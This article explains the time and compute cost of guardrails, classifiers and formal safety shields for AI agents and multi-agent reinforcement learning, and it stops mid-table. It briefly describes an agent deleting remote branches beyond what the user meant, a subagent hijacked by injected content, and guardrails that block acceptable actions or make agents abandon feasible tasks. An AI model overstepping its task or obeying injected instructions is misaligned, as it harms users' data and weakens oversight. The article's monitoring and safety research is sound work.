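# The runtime cost of ethical evaluators, shields and guardrails in multi-agent systems

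## What are shields, guardrails and norm checkers, and how is their cost measured?

A multi-agent system is a group of programs or robots that each choose their own actions while sharing an environment or a task. Examples include robots crossing the same warehouse floor and language models splitting up a programming job. Since nobody approves every move by hand, builders often add a screening component, which inspects a proposed action and allows, changes or blocks it. Each run of this component is called a check. A screening component that applies moral or social norms is an ethical evaluator, whether it learned the norms from examples or follows written rules. Checks take time and computing power, and an agent may need one at every step, so they affect how fast the system works and perhaps whether its owners leave them switched on.

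### Where a check sits

Claude Code, a programming assistant made by Anthropic, is one example. A main agent, which is a language model, reads the user's request and can hand parts of the work to subagents, which are further runs of a model with their own instructions. The agents act on the user's files only through tool calls, which are structured requests, such as shell commands, that the surrounding software carries out. The check happens after an agent writes a tool call and before the software runs it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a search pattern and issued a command to delete the matches. In auto mode, a classifier reads such a command before it runs and blocks it, because the user may have meant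 only the local copies.

Delegation needs its own check because a subagent receives the main agent's instruction in place of the user's request, which makes any task look authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent hands work out, and again when the results return, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. Developers can easily put checks in the wrong place. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building software, warns that input checks run only on the first agent in a chain and output checks only on the agent that gives the final answer. It advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

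*OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, describes what happens after a guardrail's verdict. If the guardrail allows the action, the software executes it. If the guardrail blocks it, the environment stays unchanged, and the agent receives a short explanation and proposes another action. Each block therefore adds at least one more round of work for the agent.

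### Three families of screening component

A shield needs a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shielding to agents that learn by trial and error. The designer writes a safety rule in formal logic and a coarse description of how the environment can respond to each action. An algorithm then treats this as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent within those states.

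One example is a water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second, and the valve, once open, must stay open for three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because from 94 the level could reach 100 within those three seconds. The tank must also not run dry, so when the level gets too low, the shield makes the agent open the valve until the water reaches 4 litres. The guarantee holds only if the description of the tank is accurate. If the real inflow were 3 litres per second, the same shield would let the tank overflow. With several agents, the algorithm has to consider combinations of their states, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents.

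Norm checkers work from written rules. The simplest ones match patterns in the text of a command. More sophisticated ones use deontic logic, which sorts norms into obligations, permissions and prohibitions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) translates the agent's current state and the applicable norms into a version of this logic in which exceptions can override rules. A theorem prover then derives conclusions, which determine whether the learning agent is punished, so the prover runs during training.

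*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) points out that a probabilistic model can lower the chance of a violation but cannot guarantee that none will occur, and it turns to symbolic rules for that guarantee. But Alcaraz (2026) notes in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that designers often have to handcraft the norms, and that finding the reasons that suspend or reinstate a norm may be even harder.

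The third family, guardrail models, replaces the rule engine with a trained classifier. A looser variant, the LLM judge, is a general language model prompted to assess the action, often after writing out its reasoning. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the guardrail that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents. A model with 30 billion parameters reads the message and a description of what the agent is for, then answers with a single token, allow or block. Uber can change the policy by editing the description, without retraining the model. The guardrail checks the user's request and the agent's final reply, but not the tool calls in between.

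The families overlap in practice, and a system's family is a poor predictor of its runtime. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which timed several systems for agents that act in a physical or simulated space, classes both AgentSpec and RoboSafe as rule-based. AgentSpec matches strings and states, and its time per episode rounds to zero. RoboSafe has a language model reason about every low-level action and took 22.81 seconds, the longest of the systems compared.

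The family a check belongs to also doesn't determine what it looks for. Safety criteria concern physical or operational harm, such as a collision or an overflowing tank. Security criteria concern attacks, leaked data and stolen credentials. Norms are broader. Alcaraz gives traffic law as an example of a legal norm, queuing as a social one and fairness in automated decisions as an ethical one. Most published cost measurements cover safety and security. They carry over to an ethical evaluator only if it needs no more context and its answer can be just as short. That seems doubtful for a question like whether a hiring agent treated two applicants fairly.

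### Costs paid once and costs paid at every action

Computing a shield, writing rules and training a classifier all happen before the system runs, and the time they take is spread over every later action. A shield that takes an hour to compute adds 3.6 milliseconds per action over a million actions. Alshiekh and colleagues took between 0.6 and 2 seconds to compute shields for two small grid worlds and a simulated car. Once computed, a shield only has to track which state it is in and look up the permitted actions.

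Unlike the setup cost, the running cost recurs with every action. Designers can partly choose whether computation happens before the run or during it. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) moves the safety computation into the run. As soon as the agent leaves one decision point, the shield starts working out how risky each action at the next one would be, while the other agents keep moving. This avoids analysing situations that never arise, but the shield has to finish before the agent reaches the next decision point. Setup work on rules and policies is also unlikely to be done only once. Pal and colleagues observe that production agents keep acquiring new prompts, tools and capabilities, so the description of what they may do has to be updated.

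### Delay, throughput and compute

Latency is the time a check takes, and added latency is the part of that time the agent has to wait for. A check adds latency only if it lengthens the critical path, the chain of steps that determines a task's total time. Suppose a main agent waits for two subagents working in parallel, one of which needs 40 seconds and the other 60. A ten-second check on the faster subagent doesn't delay the task, while the same check on the slower one delays it by ten seconds, though the computing bill is the same in both cases.

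Throughput is the number of checks or tasks that given hardware completes per second, and operators can often raise it by accepting higher latency. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports measurements of a small language model on an Nvidia B300 chip. With one user, the model produced 445 tokens (word fragments) per second, one every 2.15 milliseconds. With sixteen users, the total rose to 2,346 per second, but each user waited 6.35 milliseconds for a token. Both researchers are developing a rival chip, though these figures are bench measurements of the Nvidia one. A guardrail that uses little processor time per check on a busy server may therefore still be slow for the agent waiting on it, so a latency figure is hard to interpret unless the load is also reported.

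Overhead is the extra time, compute or money that screening uses, as a share of what the same system uses without it. A system can have a large compute overhead and no time overhead.

An average can hide slow checks. If nine checks take 0.1 seconds each and the tenth takes 2.1 seconds, the mean is 0.3 seconds, which matches none of them, while the median, or middle value, is 0.1 seconds. Engineers also track the 90th and 99th percentiles, the times that 90% and 99% of checks do not exceed, because people notice slow cases. The mean is still the right measure for the total time of a long task, since the delays add up, but it is misleading for a single wait. If each check independently has a one-in-ten chance of being slow, an agent that runs one check at each of twenty steps has an 88% chance of meeting at least one slow check.

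Real systems are about as lopsided. *Parallax* (2026) first tests actions against a written policy, then sends some to a language model. The policy check took under a millisecond, while the language model took 2.1 seconds at the median and 4.8 seconds at the 99th percentile. An average over both would mostly reflect how many difficult actions the test contained.

### The accounting identity

The time a screened task takes has three parts:

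task time with screening = task time without it + waiting for checks + (blocked actions × time to recover from a block)

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps of 3 seconds each, so the task lasts 60 seconds without checks. These numbers are invented, but their scale is realistic. In *CURA* (2026), a study of computer-use agents, an ordinary task averaged 20 steps, and in *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) the agent needed 3.75 seconds per step. A 0.3-second check before every action adds 6 seconds. Suppose the check also wrongly blocks two acceptable actions, and each time the agent spends one more step finding an alternative, which must also be checked. Each wrong block then adds 3.3 seconds. Together the two add 6.6 seconds, more than the twenty original checks, and bring the total to 72.6 seconds.

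If each check instead runs while the agent works on its next step, the agent no longer has to wait for it. A false alarm still delays the agent by 3.3 seconds, because it discards 0.3 seconds of new work and repeats a step. The processor still performs 22 checks, which take 6.6 seconds of computing.

| Case | Agent's own steps | Waiting for checks | Recovery from two false alarms | Total | Time overhead |
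|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 60 s | 0 s | 0 s | 60 s | none |
| Check before each action | 60 s | 6 s | 6.6 s | 72.6 s | 21% |
| Check in parallel | 60 s | 0 s | 6.6 s | 66.6 s | 11% |
| Faster agent (0.5 s steps), check before each action | 10 s | 6 s | 1.6 s | 17.6 s | 76% |

With parallel checking, an action may happen before the check finishes. OpenAI's agent software runs input checks in parallel by default, and according to its documentation, the model may already have used tokens or run tools when a guardrail triggers. Acting before the check finishes is tolerable for a database search but much less so for a bank transfer.

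In the last row, the check is unchanged, but the overhead more than triples because the agent is faster. This matters for future systems, and *StepGuard* (2026) reports measurements that can illustrate it. Its guardrail took 599.9 milliseconds per check and ran 4.22 times per task on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. That added up to 2.53 seconds, or 7.24% of the total task time. If everything except the guardrail ran ten times faster, the same 2.53 seconds would be about 44% of the total. The guardrail may also get faster, and if it speeds up by the same factor as the rest, its share will stay the same.

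### What false alarms do to the sum

The last term of the identity depends on the false alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable actions that the check blocks, and the miss rate, which is the share of unacceptable actions that it allows. Tightening a check usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false alarm rate. Because most actions that agents propose are acceptable, even a small false alarm rate can mean that most of the blocked actions were acceptable.

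Two false alarms in twenty actions is a lot for a well-tuned check. Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff. At that rate, a 20-step task would have a false alarm in about one of every 12 or 13 runs, and waiting for the checks would far outweigh recovering from false alarms. The acceptable rate depends on what an alarm triggers. *RESCUE* (2026) calculated it for monitors that interrupt a robot when it seems about to fail at its task. In one setting, the interruptions would have been worthwhile only at a false alarm rate of 1.01% or less, and the monitor's actual rate was 7.25%.

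Published averages often combine the time a guardrail takes to run with the time the agent then takes to replan. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), a guardrail that sends feedback to the agent raised the average step time from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds. That increase includes both, and in the worst case they added 24.17 seconds to a single step.

The identity also assumes that the agent recovers, but sometimes it gives up. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports that 55 of 300 runs of a coding agent lost useful work after the researchers added guardrails. The main problem was that the agent abandoned feasible tasks. A block can also save time. In *CURA*, a check at the start refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks, and the 20 refusals together cost less than one average task. Each of the seven impossible tasks it missed cost 2.8 times the average.

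### Reading is fast, writing is slow

When a check uses a language model, much of the delay depends on how the model handles text. During the input phase, called prefill, the chip processes all the tokens in parallel. This makes full use of the chip's arithmetic units, so even long inputs go through quickly.

During decoding, the model generates its output one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for every token, which takes up most of the decoding time.

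Models read tokens much faster than they write them. In *The Cost of Context* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2026), a model with 8 billion parameters read about 112,000 tokens in 3.54 seconds. In the same time, the smaller model on the newer B300 chip, serving one user, would write roughly 1,650. Ruf and Detyniecki also found that, with short inputs and efficient serving software, an output token takes about 850 times as much energy as an input token.

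The length of a guardrail's verdict can affect its running time more than the length of the text it inspects. *SAFETY SENTRY* compared two guardrail models on the same type of chip. Meta's Llama Guard 3 wrote 3 tokens on average and took 0.15 seconds per step. The other model wrote 78 tokens and took 1.57 seconds, though other differences between the models may explain some of the extra time. The longer verdict gives the operator a reason and, in doubtful cases, a question to answer. With the three-token verdict, the operator has to search the whole record to find out what was wrong.

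## Why does a safety shield become expensive as agents are added?

A shield contains no language model, so checking an action doesn't require generating a written verdict. Most of the computation happens before the shield is used, when an algorithm works out which actions are safe in each situation. This takes seconds for one agent in a small world. With several agents, the number of combinations multiplies, and researchers have had to give up at three agents and, in one case, at two. These measurements cover physical safety, mostly collisions, and not ethical norms.

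### Reinforcement learning with one agent and with several

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward. Over many attempts the agent adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. To find out what works, it has to try actions whose results it doesn't know yet, including harmful ones.

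In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn and act at once in a shared environment. What happens next, and whether it is safe, depends on the joint action, which is the combination of all their choices. For example, a robot can safely step left unless another robot steps into the same cell.

A shield blocks colliding moves whatever the reward, so the designer doesn't have to find a penalty high enough to prevent collisions but low enough that agents still pursue their targets. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) tested penalties without a shield, using two agents on small grid maps and raising the penalty step by step. When each agent learned independently, no penalty guaranteed an end to collisions. On two of the maps, agents that faced a high penalty avoided some collisions because they stopped trying to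 reach their targets.

### From a safety rule to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues developed the method for one agent, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues adapted it to several. Software turns the designer's coarse model of the environment and safety rule into two automata, diagrams of states connected by labelled arrows. One automaton tracks what the environment can do after each action. The other tracks the rule and enters an error state as soon as something breaks it.

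ElSayed-Aly and colleagues explain this with a corridor of six cells. A blue agent stands in cell 3 and an orange one in cell 4. Each can move left, move right or stay, and earns a reward for reaching either end. The environment automaton tracks only the signed distance between the agents, which reduces 36 pairs of positions to 11 distances. The safety rule is that the agents must never share a cell or swap places. When blue is just left of orange, this excludes three of the nine joint actions: orange moves left while blue stays, blue moves right while orange stays, or the two swap places.

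The algorithm then combines the automata into their product. Each state of the product pairs a state of the environment with a state of the rule, which shows whether the rule has been broken. In the water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues, the product has 602 states.

The product defines a two-player game. The environment chooses the next observation from those the model allows, and the agents, acting as a single player, reply with a joint action. The agents win if play never reaches an error state. The algorithm starts with all the safe states and deletes any state where the environment has a move that leaves the agents with no reply that keeps play inside the set. Each deletion can mean that other states must be deleted too, so the algorithm repeats the sweep until nothing changes. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield permits exactly the actions that lead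 into it.

Suppose there is one empty cell between blue and orange. They aren't neighbours, so the part of the rule about neighbours doesn't apply. But if both step inwards, they land in the same cell. That state is outside the winning region, so the shield blocks this joint action too. In more complex worlds, the unsafe state may be many steps ahead, as when a car has to brake long before it reaches a cliff.

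When the agents propose a forbidden joint action, the shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues substitutes a permitted one that changes as few agents' moves as possible. If the orange agent tries to step onto the blue one, the shield keeps orange in place and leaves blue's move unchanged. It also gives orange a small penalty to learn from. Blocking an action doesn't require another round of deliberation, though it may send an agent on a longer route.

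### How fast the game grows

On a 10 × 10 grid, a single agent that can move in four directions or stay put has 100 positions and 5 actions, which makes 500 pairs of position and action. With *n* agents there are 100ⁿ joint positions and 5ⁿ joint actions, or 500ⁿ pairs, so each additional agent multiplies the work by 500. The last two columns below assume, for illustration, an algorithm that examines a million pairs per second and a table that stores one bit per pair.

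| Agents | Joint positions | Joint actions | Pairs | Time for one sweep | Size of table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 500 | under 1 ms | 63 bytes |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 | 250,000 | 0.25 s | 31 kB |
| 3 | 1 million | 125 | 125 million | 2 minutes | 16 MB |
| 4 | 100 million | 625 | 6.25 × 10¹⁰ | 17 hours | 7.8 GB |
| 5 | 10 billion | 3,125 | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 1 year | 3.9 TB |

A faster computer doesn't help much here. One that is 500 times faster handles one more agent in the same time.

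The shield can be much smaller than this count suggests. A good abstraction, such as the distance in the corridor, merges many positions, and synthesis tools can often represent large sets of states compactly instead of listing them. The shield can also be much larger, because the rule has states of its own, and Alshiekh and colleagues point out that these multiply with the states of the environment model. A rule that only forbids certain situations adds almost nothing, but a rule about what has happened over time needs memory, and many ethical norms are of this kind. Suppose a courtesy norm says that no robot may have to give way four times in a row. The shield must then remember a count from 0 to 3 for every robot. With four robots, that multiplies the size of the table by 4⁴, or 256, from 7.8 GB to about 2 TB.

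The time needed to compute a shield depends mainly on the number of variables and how finely the model divides them, so the number of agents is only a rough guide. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) tried to compute one shield for a column of three cars, two of them driven by agents. The variables were the speed of each car and the length of each gap, and the rule required every gap to stay between 0 and 200 metres. The researchers stopped the computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. At that pace, it would have needed more than 400 hours. They then lowered the maximum gap to 50 metres, which left about one-sixteenth as many combinations of the two gaps, and obtained a shield in 78 minutes.

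Hidden information adds more computation, because an agent that can't see the whole state has to track the set of states it might be in, and a hundred possible states have about 10³⁰ subsets. *Online* computation (discussed below) doesn't remove this problem. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes a single shield as intractable for large problems of this type.

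### One shield for two agents, and none for four

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested a centralised shield, which monitors all the agents together, on four grid maps where two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. The agents learned with CQ-learning, an algorithm that lets agents act independently until it detects a conflict between them. After 1,000 training episodes, the researchers compared shielded and unshielded agents, averaging the results over ten runs.

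| Map | Steps, no shield | Steps, shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, shield | Collisions, no shield | Collisions, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 8.66 | 7.03 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 10.96 | 12.08 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 0.20 | 0 |
| MIT | 42.93 | 28.38 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 0.90 | 0 |
| SUNY | 13.97 | 11.97 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 0.30 | 0 |

The shield removed every collision. Shielded agents also took between 14% and 34% fewer steps than unshielded ones on three of the maps, and 10% more on the fourth. Such reductions are unusual for a screening component. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that unsafe moves can destabilise learning, and that removing them helps. With more training, the unshielded agents might have caught up.

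Each shield in the experiments also took less than two minutes to compute on an ordinary computer with an Intel i5 processor and 16 GB of memory. But on these maps the researchers failed to produce a centralised shield for more than two agents. A somewhat larger computer wouldn't have been enough, because going from two agents to four on the 10 × 10 grid multiplies the pairs counted above by 250,000. If time and memory grew in proportion, a shield that took one second and one megabyte for two agents would take almost three days and 250 gigabytes for four.

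Four agents still need a shield. In two further tests, four agents crossed an open space in which positions were multiples of 0.1. They learned with MADDPG, which uses neural networks and can handle more agents than CQ-learning. Without a shield, they collided about 207 times over 20,000 training episodes in one layout and about 14,419 in the other. A centralised shield was infeasible for both layouts, so the researchers divided the space among several smaller shields.

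A centralised shield also causes delays at runtime that synthesis time doesn't include. It checks joint actions, so it can't respond until every agent has sent its proposal, and no agent can move until it receives the response. The slowest agent or the worst network connection therefore sets the pace for the whole group. Brorholt and colleagues consider this constant communication often unrealistic. Communication takes almost no time in a simulation on one computer, so simulated results don't show the delay.

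### What the table costs once it exists

Each check is just a look-up in the finished table. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, timed these checks for a single agent, using a Python prototype on one processor core. A classical shield, which forbids any action that could ever lead to a bad state, handled between 2,200 and 2,900 checks per second. Each check took less than half a millisecond, including the time to simulate the environment. The rate fell only from 2,700 for the smallest model, which had 15 states, to 2,200 for the largest, which had about 87,000. The shield used an extra 1 to 11 megabytes of memory.

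Those shields took little compute but could be very strict. In one test, on a 5 × 3 grid with slippery cells and a pit, the classical shield allowed only 2% of the choices made by an agent trained without regard for safety. A shield that accepted up to a 20% chance of falling in allowed 97% of them. This second shield had to store past choices and solve a small optimisation problem at each step, so it needed 40 megabytes instead of 4.5 and ran 2,100 checks per second instead of 2,700. That difference in speed would hardly matter for most robots.

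With more agents, the table may no longer fit in memory. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) used a shield to protect one player from up to four ghosts in the arcade game Pac-Man. Even after they left out everything irrelevant to safety, one maze had about 10¹² states. They therefore computed the table one decision at a time, looked only ten steps ahead and treated each ghost separately.

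Building the shield took 584 seconds for one ghost in a 9 × 7 maze and 19,941 seconds, or about five and a half hours, for four ghosts in a 27 × 25 maze. The number of separate calculations rose about 46-fold, close to the increase expected from four times as many ghosts and eleven times as many cells. This growth is much slower than a factor of 500 per agent, but it depends on treating the ghosts one by one. That works because the shield doesn't control the ghosts and the model treats the risks of meeting each of them as independent. A shield that has to choose moves for all the agents can't separate them so easily.

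The short look-ahead also made the shield less effective against several ghosts. During training, the shielded player won 84% of games against one ghost but only 7% against three and none against four, because ten steps of warning aren't enough to avoid being surrounded. The shield still raised the player's average score in every maze.

### Computing safety on the way to the next decision

*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* introduced online shielding, which avoids such a table by analysing each decision shortly before the agent reaches it. For example, a robot in a corridor has nothing to decide until the next crossing, so the shield can analyse that decision while the robot travels.

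*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. When the robot enters the corridor, the software lists every state that all the agents could be in when the robot reaches the crossing, and every state that could follow within a fixed number of further steps, called the look-ahead. The list has to cover everything the other agents might do in the meantime. A model checker, a program that computes probabilities from a formal model, then finds the collision risk of each exit from the crossing, assuming the robot chooses as safely as possible afterwards.

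The shield blocks an exit if its risk is too high compared with that of the safest exit. If the designer accepts up to twice the lowest risk and the safest exit carries a 1% risk, exits with a risk of up to 2% remain open. The safest exit always remains open, so the robot always has an option, even if every exit is bad. When another agent commits to a route, the software can update the result and reuse much of the earlier calculation.

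This guarantee is weaker than the safety game's because it covers only the look-ahead and depends on a model of how likely the other agents are to take each route. The safety game requires only a model of what is possible.

Könighofer and colleagues measured the delay in a two-player version of the computer game Snake, with 200 calculations for each setting. Up to a look-ahead of 17 steps, every calculation took less than a second. At 20 steps the average was still under a second, but the slowest calculation took about three seconds, more than triple the worst case at 17 steps. Near 30 steps the average exceeded ten seconds and the slowest calculations took minutes. If the worst case kept tripling every three steps, it would pass 80 seconds by step 29, which fits the reported minutes.

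A look-ahead of 15 was enough to make the shield useful. A simple learning agent won 96 of 100 games with the shield, compared with 54 without it, and the shielded agent never lost through a collision while training.

The effect of adding more agents is less certain because the experiments had only one opponent. Könighofer and colleagues instead derived an upper limit on the number of states. Each additional snake multiplies this limit by *l* to the power of *n*, where *l* is its length and *n* is the number of decisions it can reach within the look-ahead. A snake of length 10 with three decisions ahead would multiply the states by up to 1,000. The real growth is probably slower, because lengthening both snakes from 10 to 15 barely changed the measured time, although the formula gives about eleven times as many states. The growth is still exponential in the number of agents, but only within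 a smaller region of space and time. This shield also protects only one agent, so if every robot in a warehouse ran its own, the total computing would grow again with the number of robots.

Online shielding can also use more computing than a table. At one second per decision, about 20,000 decisions would use as much processor time as Jansen and colleagues needed for their largest maze, and a robot could make that many in weeks. Online shielding might still be the better choice, since much of the work causes no delay and the map can change from day to day.

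Removing a shield after training saves computation at runtime, but the agent then performs worse. Könighofer and colleagues trained an agent to play aggressively behind a shield, and it won 906 of 1,000 games with the shield on but only 698 with it off, compared with 870 for an agent trained and tested without one. The shielded agent had never experienced a collision, so it had learned less about avoiding them. Penalising it for every blocked move helped, but without the shield it still did worse than the agent trained without one.

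### When the answer comes late

Online shielding has no upper limit on its computing time, so an agent may reach the crossing before the shield has finished and have to wait. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where the average time between decisions is longer than the average analysis time, and where the agent has an alternative such as waiting.

Waiting for a late calculation is itself an action, and it may be unsafe while other agents are still moving. A car on a motorway can't safely stop to wait. A warehouse robot usually can, but it may be standing in another robot's path.

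The designer can make a late answer less likely by shortening the look-ahead, at the risk of missing slower dangers, as in the Pac-Man mazes with three and four ghosts. The agent can also fall back on an earlier result. The first calculation starts when the agent enters the corridor, so if a later update doesn't finish in time, the agent still has an answer, though it takes less account of what the other agents have done since.

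None of this helps much when agents decide at every step, as they do on the grids used by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues. That leaves almost no travelling time in which to do the calculation, and each step of look-ahead adds another decision to analyse. Könighofer and colleagues expect their method would probably not work in such cases.

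## Can a shield for many agents be made cheaper and stay safe?

A single shield for the whole group becomes too large at three or four agents, so researchers have built several small ones instead. In the best cases, this cuts the computation from hours to seconds. But a small shield has to assume something about the agents it doesn't cover, and its guarantee fails if that assumption is wrong. Most tests concern collisions or other physical harm, and a few concern rules about giving way.

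### One shield for each region

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues divided the map into blocks and computed a factored shield for each one. Each shield covers only the agents currently in its block. On the grid maps, each block measured 3 × 3 cells.

An agent needs approval from the shields on both sides to cross a border. Suppose one shield covers cells 1 to 3 of the six-cell corridor and another covers cells 4 to 6. The blue agent stays in cell 3, and the orange agent tries to enter it from cell 4. The left shield blocks the move because the two would collide. Even if the right shield has approved the departure, the software cancels it and orange stays in cell 4. Because a move can be cancelled this way, the right shield can't let another agent into cell 4 until orange has left.

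Factored shields worked in both four-agent layouts that were too large for a centralised shield, and the agents had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes.

With factored shields, agents lose some time at the borders. On the two-agent maps, where both designs are possible, they took between 4% and 17% more steps than with a centralised shield. On one map the average reward fell from 73.94 to 37.96. In the four-agent layout where unshielded agents collided about 14,419 times, they still earned more reward than the shielded ones, because each collision carried only a small penalty.

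The saving depends on having few agents in each block. An agent in a 3 × 3 block has 9 positions and 5 actions, which makes 45 pairs. Two agents have about 2,000 joint pairs and four have 4.1 million, even without counting requests to join or leave. The designer must set the maximum number of agents per block in advance. A high limit brings back the exponential growth, while a low one makes further agents wait outside. Covering more empty floor adds little computation because it only takes more blocks, but a busy crossing adds a lot. Brorholt and colleagues likewise object that factored shields save little unless very few agents ever interact.

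### Shields that merge when agents meet

Fixed borders can also hold up agents that are in no danger. Suppose two agents move in single file, and the leader is about to cross into the next block. The follower could safely take the cell the leader is vacating, but the follower's shield has no information about the next block. It must allow for the leader being turned back, so it stops the follower.

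*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) replaces the fixed blocks with shields that move with the agents. Each shield covers the states that its agent can reach in the next *k* steps. When agents come close together, the software merges their shields into one, which can approve coordinated moves. When the agents separate, it splits the shield. It also computes a new shield whenever an old one expires or an agent is about to leave the area its shield covers.

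In grid worlds with four agents, factored and dynamic shields both prevented every collision, and agents with dynamic shields reached their targets in fewer steps. Xiao and colleagues then tested up to 12 agents in an unbounded continuous space, where factored shields could not be computed in advance. Agents with dynamic shields still had no collisions. With 12 agents, those that were only penalized for colliding averaged 26 to 44 collisions.

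The computing time this takes is unknown, because Xiao and colleagues did not analyse it. They acknowledge that if all the agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a single centralised shield. Crowding therefore removes the saving here too, and does so during the run, while the agents are waiting for an answer. A merged shield must also wait for every member's proposal, as a centralised shield does.

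The guarantee is also weaker, since the shield checks only *k* steps ahead. Suppose a vehicle needs five steps to stop and its shield checks three steps ahead. Each new shield finds no collision within its three steps until the vehicle is too close to stop. Brorholt and colleagues raise this objection. Xiao and colleagues offer a proof of safety, but it assumes that each new shield starts from a state with a safe way out. They also gave the agents a strong brake in the collision-free tests. In a further test without the brake, where the system had to learn its own model of how agents move, the safety rate stayed above 90% with up to eight agents.

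### Relying on the car behind

Brorholt and colleagues wanted shields that need no communication. Their main example extends the column to ten cars, nine of them driven by agents, and keeps the same limits on the gaps. Each agent observes its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Once a second it brakes, coasts or accelerates.

Only the last car can have its own shield that keeps the gap in front of it safe. No such shield exists for the other cars, because the car behind may run into them, and in this model a crash brings both cars to a standstill. A stationary car can't control the gap in front of it, however carefully it drove before. Shield synthesis has to allow for everything that the rest of the world might do, so it finds no state from which the car is certain to stay safe. Measuring the gap behind as well wouldn't help, because the car still couldn't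 stop the other one from hitting it.

The solution is assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique from program verification. The last car's shield guarantees that the car will never hit the one in front, so the designer can remove that collision from the model before computing the next car's shield. That shield provides the same guarantee to the car ahead of it, and so on up the column. Computing the shields this way fixes each car's responsibilities in advance, so the cars don't need to exchange messages on the road.

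For two agents and gaps of up to 50 metres, the local shields took 3 seconds to compute, compared with 78 minutes for the centralised one. For gaps of up to 200 metres, where the researchers had given up on computing a centralised shield, one local shield took 6.5 seconds. All nine agents face the same situation, so the researchers reused that shield for each of them, and adding a car to the column requires no further synthesis.

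In the second, more complicated case study, ten chemical production units pass liquid to one another and to two consumers. Each unit has nine possible actions, so there are about 3.5 billion joint actions. No tank may overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers must not run dry. One of those two can't guarantee this by itself, because its external supplier can't always meet the demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required that none of the ten units run dry, which lets each unit rely on those upstream. They needed only two different shields, which took less than a second to compute. The new rule is stricter than the original, which allowed eight of the units to run empty.

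The method requires people to supply the guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". The guarantees must also be ordered so that each agent relies only on agents earlier in the list. Otherwise the argument can become circular, because if each of two agents behaves safely only as long as the other does, nothing establishes that either will. Every agent must also keep its shield. If one car in the column drove without one, none of the cars ahead could rely on it any longer.

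### Guarantees that depend on each other

Some tasks have no natural order. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. If each shield has to guarantee safety whatever the other agent does, both agents must always choose 0. That rules out the outcome in which only the first agent chooses 1, which is safe and may earn the most reward. If the second agent commits to choosing 0, the first can safely choose 1.

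Adalat and colleagues call such a set of commitments a contract. Their software generates candidate contracts and checks each one as a whole, so the guarantees hold even when agents rely on each other in a circle. During training, a selection algorithm tries out the contracts that passed and favours those with the highest team reward. It switches contracts only between episodes, so every episode runs under one complete contract.

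Suitable contracts can be rare. The software certified 22 of the 12,001 candidates it considered for a small car platoon, and 16 of 1,369 for a warehouse. In the warehouse, a robot without a load must not keep blocking one that carries a requested shelf. This rule is closer to a social norm than to collision avoidance. Independent local shields can't enforce it, because whether the way is clear depends on what both robots do in the same step. Many norms about queuing and taking turns probably depend on joint actions in the same way.

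But the certification works on the joint states of all the agents, combined with the state of every commitment, so it keeps much of the growth in states that Brorholt and colleagues avoid. The test problems were small, with two learning agents in five environments and three in the sixth. In the car platoon, speeds went up to 2 metres per second and gaps up to 20 metres, a tenth of the limits that Brorholt and colleagues used. The reported training times also exclude the time spent searching for contracts. Contracts allow more useful behaviour and need less manual work, but nobody has yet shown that they scale to large teams.

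### Splitting up what an agent can't see

Splitting the map also helps a lot when an agent can't see the whole state. Four groups of 25 states have about 134 million subsets in total, compared with about 10³⁰ for a single group of 100.

*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* uses this idea for a single agent in four kinds of grid world. The researchers mostly divided each map into quadrants, and they also divided up the position of any moving opponent. The agent may take an action only if every shield that covers one of its possible locations permits that action. The researchers stopped any computation that ran for more than 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

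| Task | One shield | Several smaller shields |
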